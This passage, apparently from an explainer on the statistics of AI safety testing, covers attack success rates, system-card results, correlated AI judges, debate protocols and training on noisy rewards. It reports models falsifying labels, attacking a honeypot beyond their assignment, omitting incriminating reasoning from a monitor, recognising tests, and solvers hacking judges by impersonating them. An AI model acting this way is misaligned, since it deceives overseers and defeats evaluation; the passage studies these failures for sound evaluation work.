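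The control needs enough trials of its own. Suppose a campaign breaks the known-bad system in 18 of 20 runs. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% lower limit is only about 72%. If an acceptable system would be broken 10% of the time, one failed campaign against the new system has a likelihood ratio of 0.11 at the observed rate and 0.31 at the lower limit. A cautious tester should use 0.31, so two failed campaigns provide roughly as much evidence as one would at the observed rate.

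The success rate against acceptable systems is harder to find, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, which makes the evidence look weaker. Any control will also exaggerate the test's ability to catch the new system if the new system recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, while the known-bad system does not recognise it.

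### Detecting an improvement

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the last. Showing this takes many more attempts than showing that one model's rate is low. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts per system is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,680

The bracket in the middle adds the variances of the two systems' results, and the denominator is the square of the difference. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per system, while 299 clean attempts are enough to rule out a 1% rate for one system. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the expected counts are about five harmful responses against two or three, and the power is 23% in Kaur's simulations. Common faults are much easier to compare, and detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes only about 430 prompts per system.

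Giving both systems the same prompts can reduce these numbers, as it does for debates. In the most favourable case, every prompt that breaks the better system also breaks the worse one. Five prompts that break only the worse system would then be significant, and about 1,350 shared prompts would give an 80% chance of finding at least five.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

A comparison of two attack success rates can be meaningless even with a large sample. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the rates must represent quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

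Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition is a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the experimenters collected 392 responses per prompt, picked the most promising one and counted the prompt as broken if that response was harmful. For the second, they collected one response per prompt. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The first method may be better, but we can't tell from these success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to comparing the three-year survival of patients on one treatment with the two-year survival of patients on another.

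Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much repetition alone achieves. An earlier study had tried many attack methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, each with about 50 attempts per prompt. The best method scored 88%, and most of the others scored less than 60%. Its baseline was a single attempt at the unmodified prompt, which succeeded 31% of the time. When they repeated the unmodified prompts 50 times, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the attack methods may have been no better than repeating the unmodified prompt.

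No simple formula converts a single-attempt success rate into a rate for many attempts. If 20% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is still 20% after 49 attempts, but if every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, it is nearly 100%. Real systems fall in between. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes, the success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth.

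Testers who keep the full record of attempts can calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. *Cortex* calculates the probability that a random selection of *k* recorded attempts contains at least one success. If 2 of 50 attempts succeeded, the probability for 10 attempts is 1 − (40 × 39)/(50 × 49), or 36%. Two studies with different numbers of attempts can then be compared at the smaller number.

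The second condition can fail when the prompts aren't actually harmful. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten prompts on political activities and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. A high attack success rate on such prompts doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

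It can also fail because of the judge. The expected measured rate is

measured rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless responses flagged

Suppose attacks on two systems truly succeed half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. For system B, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless responses, so the measured success rate is 60%. For system A, the judge catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. B looks much worse, although the two systems are equally safe. More attempts would only make this false difference more statistically significant. Such uneven errors occur in practice. One study found that judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting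 the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

### A system card judged by these standards

Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, does better by including counts for several results, so readers can calculate the intervals.

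| Test | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | 17 of 10,000 runs | 0.10% to 0.27% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36 of 100 |
| The same, with the harm explained | 0 of 20,000 runs | below 0.015% (one-sided) | |
| Attacks outside the permitted scope, internet use explicitly ruled out (UK AI Security Institute) | 2 of 500 runs | 0.05% to 1.4% | GPT-6 Astra with no mention of the internet: 60 of 499 |
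| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 tasks | 0.04% to 0.09% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73 of 54,218 |

If Apollo, a safety laboratory, had given Astra only the 100 runs it gave Sol, the test would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsifications at the first row's rate of 0.17%. The zero in the second row is convincing because the first row serves as a positive control. At the first row's rate, 20,000 runs would have produced about 34 falsifications. Explaining the harm made a clear difference here, but all 30,000 runs used one simulated research task, so they give a precise rate for that task and very little information about others.

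Another zero in the card comes from a honeypot test, in which the model works on an extremely hard security problem and could cheat by attacking a planted target outside its assignment. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can catch this behaviour, which makes Sol a good positive control. If runs are independent, a model that attacked as often as Sol would get through ten runs without an attack only about once in 3,200 tries. But the card's text doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't tell whether Astra's zero rules out an attack rate of 1%, which would take 299 runs. OpenAI cautions that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

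Astra may also have recognised some of the tests. In Apollo's evaluation at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. That conclusion is sensible, and more runs in the same environments would not change it.

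For resistance to hidden instructions, the card cites a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Both figures use the same number of attempts, which meets the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. But Astra ran with its safeguards enabled, and the text does not specify whether Sol did, so part of the gain may come from the safeguards. An attack success rate also depends on the test. On OpenAI's own test of similar attacks, only 0.21% succeeded against Astra, compared with the 8.5% estimate from Gray Swan's test.

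The coding comparison is the largest. OpenAI took real tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both models carry out the next step in a simulation. An AI monitor then flagged misbehaviour. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags. If the two sets of flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. About 30,000 tasks per model would have been enough to detect a difference of this size with 80% power.

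The weak point is the monitor, which based its verdicts on each model's written reasoning. The card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often and produced these counts. Such a large difference in detection rates may be unlikely, but the results from the 54,218 tasks cannot rule it out. OpenAI could check by planting known misbehaviour in transcripts from both models and measuring how much the monitor catches in each.

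## When do more contests stop adding evidence?

The usual way to combine several verdicts on one question is a majority vote. If each judge is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five judges are right is

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 97%

If each judge is right only 57.6% of the time, like the people who judged debates for Carro and colleagues, a majority of five is right 64% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about

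1.645² × 0.576 × 0.424 / 0.076² ≈ 115 verdicts

where 0.076 is the judge's edge over a coin toss. Stopping as soon as one side leads by ten gives similar confidence after about 60 verdicts on average. All of these numbers assume independent errors, and real judges tend to fail on the same questions.

### Correlated errors

Count each right verdict as 1 and each wrong one as 0. If judge accuracy is *a*, the average of *n* independent verdicts has a variance of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. If every pair of verdicts has a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger:

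*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number is the number of independent verdicts that would have the same variance:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The same formula gives the effective number of contests. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

| Verdicts | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
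| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

If verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, any number of them is worth at most five independent verdicts. Four supply half of that maximum, and sixteen supply 80%. When each verdict is 57.6% accurate, the majority of five independent verdicts is right about 64% of the time. Matching 115 independent verdicts would require a correlation below 1/115, or about 0.009.

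The effective number is only an approximation here because it measures the precision of the average verdict, not how often the majority is right. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 85%, and the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.31. The majority of a very large panel would be wrong on all the harder questions and therefore right only 80% of the time, less often than a single judge.

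Now suppose judges are right 98% of the time on 70% of questions and 55% of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy is still 85% and the correlation is still 0.31, but a very large panel would get every question right because accuracy on the harder questions is now above 50%.

If judges are right less than half the time on a question, adding contests makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A small effect may be enough to push accuracy that low. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, rhetorical devices moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them. If the side defending the false answer used such a device on judges who are otherwise right 57.6% of the time, and the effect were the same, their accuracy would fall to 49%. A majority vote over five contests would then be right 48% of the time, and a majority vote over 10,001 contests only 2%.

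### Panels of AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent AI judges are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6.

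A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and adding randomness to the models' output all left the effective number at about 2.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

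Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so part of this shared error may just be shared disagreement with the human majority. That can't fully explain it, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Panels of ten people, which Kohli simulated from the human labels, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges of product labels in online shopping, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes.

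More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Shared errors were 7.7 times as common as they would have been if the judges were independent.

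Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the effective number from 1.4 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right less often than that of the original three (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models were much less accurate. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the larger panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). A panel therefore needs members who are both accurate and independent, but the effective number measures only independence.

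Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found almost no benefit from juries of small models. They took the five best of 16 judges and tried all ten possible juries of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, and the worst jury scored 88.82%. They think the gain was so small because the judges made the same mistakes. Even that 0.06-point gain is doubtful, since it is half the standard error of either score and comes from picking the best of ten juries. The judges also saw the reference answer, so their task was easier than judging a debate about an unknown answer.

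### Panels of people

People's errors may be less correlated. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported that weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. They formed 72 artificial groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and weighted each vote according to the voter's confidence.

Most of this rise came from the debate rather than the voting, because both figures are for weighted votes, one before the debate and one after. Individual judges in these experiments were right 58.6% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added about 7 points. If three judges with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right 63% of the time. The unweighted majority was right 62.5% of the time, so there is no sign that the judges' errors were strongly correlated. But with only 72 groups, the 95% interval runs from 51% to 73%, which is also consistent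 with a fair amount of correlation.

Voting weighted by confidence got 47 groups right and unweighted voting got 45, which is too small a difference to show that the weights help. People's accuracy was 63.0% before they discussed the debate with each other and 62.2% after, so discussion didn't help either.

In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, none of the panel methods significantly improved AI judges' accuracy over its pre-debate level, and going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Most of the panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic, with one more judge on one side than on the other. Voting mostly preserved the majority's error. Because the researchers assigned the beliefs, the experiment is good evidence of what happens when judges share an error, but not of how often they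 do.

Discussion led copies of the same judge to conform to the majority, even when it was wrong. In panels of seven, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues varied models and personas together, so the result does not show which was responsible.

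### Why theory needs so few judgments

In theory, debate seems to need hardly any repetition. In the 2023 design for doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the opponent points to a step it considers false. The judge then checks only that step, so a longer argument need not require more human judgment.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice computes an answer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, and writes down the output of every gate. If she has cheated, Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its output and its inputs. For a circuit with *m* gates, this takes

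log₂(*m*) + 3 bits

or about 23 bits for a million gates. They also prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can settle every problem in PSPACE/poly. This is essentially the class of problems that debates of manageable length can settle at all.

If the answer to a question depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the estimated minimum is around 20 bits. Harder questions may need more. A circuit with a trillion gates would still need only about 43 bits.

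The results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, that the honest one plays perfectly and that the judge makes no errors. The last assumption matters most here because the outcome depends on a single check. If the judge gets that check wrong 15% of the time, an honest debater will lose 15% of debates. A majority vote of five independent judges would reduce this to 3%. But if judges always get a certain kind of check wrong, a dishonest debater can try to steer every debate towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and the use of human value judgments among the open problems.

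### Asking a different question

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a way to deal with such errors. He says that asking people the same question more often can remove noise, but that avoiding systematic error requires asking different questions. Suppose most judges believe that 91 is prime. Asking a thousand of them whether it is will only confirm the mistake, but asking whether 7 × 13 equals 91 will expose it.

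Nobody knows in advance which questions people get wrong, so Irving suggests assuming only that they err on at most a small fraction, ε (epsilon), of questions and designing the debate to tolerate any errors within that limit. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace people's answers with his own on any class of questions he chooses, as long as it makes up no more than ε of all questions.

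If ε is 1%, Bob might reject everything people say about compound interest, and Alice would have to support her claim another way. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim survives every choice Bob could make.

The proposal depends on what "all questions" means. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters may learn to end most debates on questions from that 1%, a problem Irving acknowledges. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

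The researcher Wei Dai objected that no experiment could verify ε, because many of the questions have no known answers to compare people's answers with. The reply was that larger and more expert teams, given more time, can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, and then lower it slightly. This second option is not a great one, as the reply acknowledged. It finds the largest error rate at which the system still makes progress on useful tasks, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

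Even a small ε can be too strict for a narrow question. If the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops running, Bob could reject every answer about that program. Those answers are a tiny share of all possible answers about programs, yet Alice may have nothing else to rely on.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, is a likely source of shared error in oversight, because everyone who knows an AI system's answer and believes the system is usually right will lean towards that answer. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

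In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on three of the four.

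On average, the conversations multiplied the odds that people gave to the model's answer by 4.5 when it was right and still by 2.2 when it was wrong. People ended up with 71% accuracy, compared with 75% for the model, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a debate with one speech per side. This made them less inclined towards the model's answer and more accurate when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better, because the model was usually right and they also trusted it less when it was right.

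More investigation by the same person may not remove the bias. In the main experiment of the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people who checked a system's answers through online research became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. The researchers caution that they tested only simple forms of oversight and that their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

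Adding more judges who know the system's answer would not help, because that knowledge would bias them all in the same direction. It is better to hide which side the system favours, as debates with randomly assigned sides do. This is harder outside experiments, because judges may guess what a capable system would say.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debate can fail even if every judge is careful and unbiased. In an obfuscated argument, a false claim rests on many smaller claims, and neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the false one. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob knows from a quick test that it isn't. Alice says the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and the rules require Bob to attack one of these two statements.

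When Alice miscounted the primes below one million, Bob could count them himself and find the half with the error. Here he can't tell which half has the error unless he can factor the number. Narrowing the range to a single factor takes about a thousand such choices. Even if Bob chose correctly 90% of the time, his chance of getting them all right would be less than one in 10⁴⁵.

Bob would therefore lose this debate every time. He would also lose if the number really were prime, so Alice's winning has a likelihood ratio of 1 whether she wins once or a hundred times.

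Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. Doubly-efficient debate avoids them by making the debaters write out the whole argument. But this gives up the main advantage of splitting a claim step by step, which is that the debaters never have to write most of the argument.

In their own solution, Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability instead of looking for the false one. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can locate the flaw, Bob can assign low probabilities and Alice cannot reliably show that any of them is unreasonable, so Bob wins. They prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more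 computation than she uses.

However, some true claims also lose. Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the main claim. An argument with 100 essential steps is not stable. If Bob lowers each step from 100% to 99% and the steps are independent, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. Requiring stability seems a reasonable tradeoff for safety, but it rules out long chains of reasoning in which every step has to hold. An early version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, which the researchers later corrected by changing the definition of stability.

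### What adds evidence

If the aim is to measure a debater's strength or a judge's accuracy, a verdict on a new question is usually worth more than another verdict on an old one. Suppose verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2 and verdicts on different questions are independent. One hundred verdicts are then worth very different amounts depending on how the tester spreads them:

| Questions | Verdicts per question | Effective number |
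|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 56 |
| 10 | 10 | 36 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.8 |

Treating repeated verdicts on the same question as independent can create false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 questions, each with ten AI verdicts, and tested whether the judges favoured one set of answers over another. They found a significant result in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 verdicts as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one observation. The new questions also have to be varied, because a hundred questions about the same story may all mislead judges in the same way.

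Someone who needs the answer to one particular question can't switch to other questions, but can choose judges who make different mistakes. Using models from different companies is not enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same one. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies. Reducing the average correlation in that panel from 0.39 to 0.20 would make its nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2.

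Checking verdicts against known answers can reveal an error that everybody shares, which varying the questions and judges can't do because a unanimous wrong verdict looks the same as a unanimous right one. If judges are right only 30% of the time on some type of question, 47 questions of that type with known answers give an 80% chance of detecting that their accuracy is not 50%. The same checks provide an estimate of the correlation between judges, and in Kohli's data that estimate stabilized after about 200 questions.

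Questions with known answers should be as hard as the questions that matter. They tend to be easier, and judges who do well on them may still share a blind spot on harder ones. Testers can use questions that specialists have studied for much longer than the judges will, or predictions that have since come true or failed. Testers should mix these questions in with the others so that neither judges nor debaters can tell which verdicts the testers will check.

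## Can a model be trained on single noisy verdicts?

A model can be trained on single verdicts if their errors are random. Training adds up the effects of many verdicts, so each one doesn't have to be right, as long as right answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a judge rewards the answers, and each step makes the better-rewarded answers slightly more likely. A small arithmetic experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used 256 answers at each of up to 500 steps. That is up to 128,000 verdicts per run, enough for random errors to largely cancel.

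Training depends mainly on the difference between the rates at which a judge approves right and wrong answers, while the weight of a win as evidence depends on the ratio of those rates. If a judge approves 3% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, but the average rewards differ by only 2 percentage points and nearly every attempt gets no reward.

### Random flips

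Suppose a right answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, but each reward flips with probability *e*, whatever the answer. A right answer then earns 1 − *e* on average and a wrong one earns *e*:

expected reward gap = (1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e*

When 40% of verdicts are wrong (*e* = 0.4), the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers is 0.2 instead of 1. This makes it harder to tell which of two ways of setting out a solution is better. If one leads to the right answer 50% of the time and the other 55%, detecting the difference with correct verdicts takes about 1,560 rewards for each method (80% power, two-sided 5% level). With *e* = 0.4, the average rewards are 50% and 51%, and detecting the difference takes about 39,200 rewards for each method, 25 times as many. As with small edges in win rates, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, or roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

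| Flip probability | Reward gap | Rewards needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 0.424 (a judge who is right 57.6% of the time) | 0.152 | 43 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) gives the same scaling for a method that learns from pairs of answers, with one in each pair labelled as better. The method's error bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2*e*) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs.

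Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate a smaller increase. In their model, the number of training steps grows only as 1/(1 − 2*e*), so training takes five times as many steps at *e* = 0.4 as at *e* = 0. But they assume that every step follows the average reward exactly, as if it used unlimited answers. With a limited number of answers, five times as many steps accumulate more random drift. Offsetting that drift takes about five times as many answers per step, which brings the total back to 25 times as many answers.

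If the two kinds of error are not equally common, the gap is

*J* = 1 − share of wrong answers approved − share of right answers rejected

Rad and colleagues show that the model improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. In their analysis, random errors change how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves instead that these errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, attribute much of this disagreement to a commonly used penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Random errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the trained model stays closer to the starting model.

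Experiments also give mixed results. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy on a mathematics test only slightly, from 75.9% to 72.0%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4.

Zhu and Kang (2026) challenge an earlier finding that a model can learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that study were right. After they removed these, accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower with training on the remaining wrong answers than with training on correct ones. Methods that correct for random flips did not help. The wrong answers were a model's own mistakes, so training on them rewarded errors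 the model was already inclined to make.

### Errors that training finds

A model can exploit a judge's systematic errors, but not its random ones. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of ordinary answers but approves 95% of wrong answers that sound authoritative. If only 1% of answers are authoritative but wrong at first, the judge is right 89% of the time. But an ordinary right answer gets an average reward of 0.90 and an authoritative wrong one gets 0.95, so training favours the wrong one. If the model comes to give only authoritative wrong answers, the judge's accuracy falls to 5%. More verdicts from the same judge would only train the model more reliably toward those answers.

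Egashira and colleagues produced this effect by adding errors to an otherwise perfect answer checker. One version approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another approved any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" version and 0.6% with the "python" version. The model trained on the "Certainly" version put that word in front of mostly correct working, while the one trained on the "python" version learned to write Python code and make up the output.

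The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. Accuracy stopped improving early when the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true one. A checker that accepted only the close answers on one side of the true one made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up worse. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English did less harm, because a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

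### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could limit judge hacking. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play both solver and critic, while the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of a difficult American school competition, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The solver's accuracy began slightly below that and soon passed it.

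They compared debate with training a solver alone before the same judge, and with using the known answers as the reward:

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of known answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

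The difference after the peak is more important. Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

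Part of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Training a lone solver equally slowly would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

Averaging the judge's eight votes on each debate reduces the effect of random variation between readings. If the judge approves a certain wrong solution in 75% of readings, a single vote gives a reward of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of 0.15, but the expected reward is 0.75 in both cases. If the judge approves a right solution to the same problem in 70% of readings, training will favour the wrong one however many votes are averaged.

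The eight votes also do not remove the variation that comes from the arguments, since all eight are on the same solution and critique. Training on one vote per debate could therefore have pushed the solver in the same direction on average, though less steadily.

The critic also hacked the judge in early runs without a word limit. Kenton and colleagues report that its long critiques consistently won and the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both get no reward, so *J* is zero and the solver has nothing to learn from. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes.

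The researchers prompted some critics to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and others to attack. After training, both kinds attacked and nitpicked in the same way. The researchers accept this because they intend to keep only the solver's first answer. Their experiment is therefore evidence about the solver's accuracy, but it gives no reason to trust the critic.

### Why another debate experiment turned out differently

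In 2026, another team ran a similar experiment, training a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with harsh, unfounded criticism, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

These two results are compatible because training can work with an inaccurate judge, as long as right solutions earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are right. At first, the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so it is accurate 82% of the time. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge approves only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy drops to 42%, but a right solution still earns 0.2 more on average than a wrong one, so the solver can keep improving, though more slowly.

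Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge held up so much better at Google DeepMind because their solver and critic still had much to learn. They point out that the other team's model had almost mastered its easier problems before training began, and they think this led that team to weaken it artificially by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also used different models, judges and rules, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered. The word limit is another likely reason, since Google DeepMind's critic also misled the judge without one.

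*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that the critic's ability may also matter. But being better than the judge at recognising right answers is not enough. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

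It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and selecting those that the judge preferred. On ten programming problems, stronger selection raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, because a fixed critic did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. Arcadia's experiment is weaker evidence about training, since selecting among existing answers cannot teach a model a new strategy. Its main tests also used only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small benefit.

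*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested training without a critic on 12 pairings of a small solver and a judge. The judge's approval rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. When Wang used known answers as the reward instead, the larger of the two solvers gained 5.4 points, so the judge's verdicts had limited its improvement. The smaller solver did not clearly improve even with known answers.

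The hacks could be very simple. One accepted solution was fluent and correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Wang asked whether hacking depends on the judge's quality or on how far the judge's ability exceeds the solver's. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less in the end (correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The judge's lead over the solver predicted this less well, and in one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and almost all of the judges were at least as large as the solvers. The judges also answered yes or no without reasoning. The study is good evidence that a larger judge can still be hacked, but it does not show what happens when a strong solver faces a much weaker judge.

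### A steady win rate in self-play

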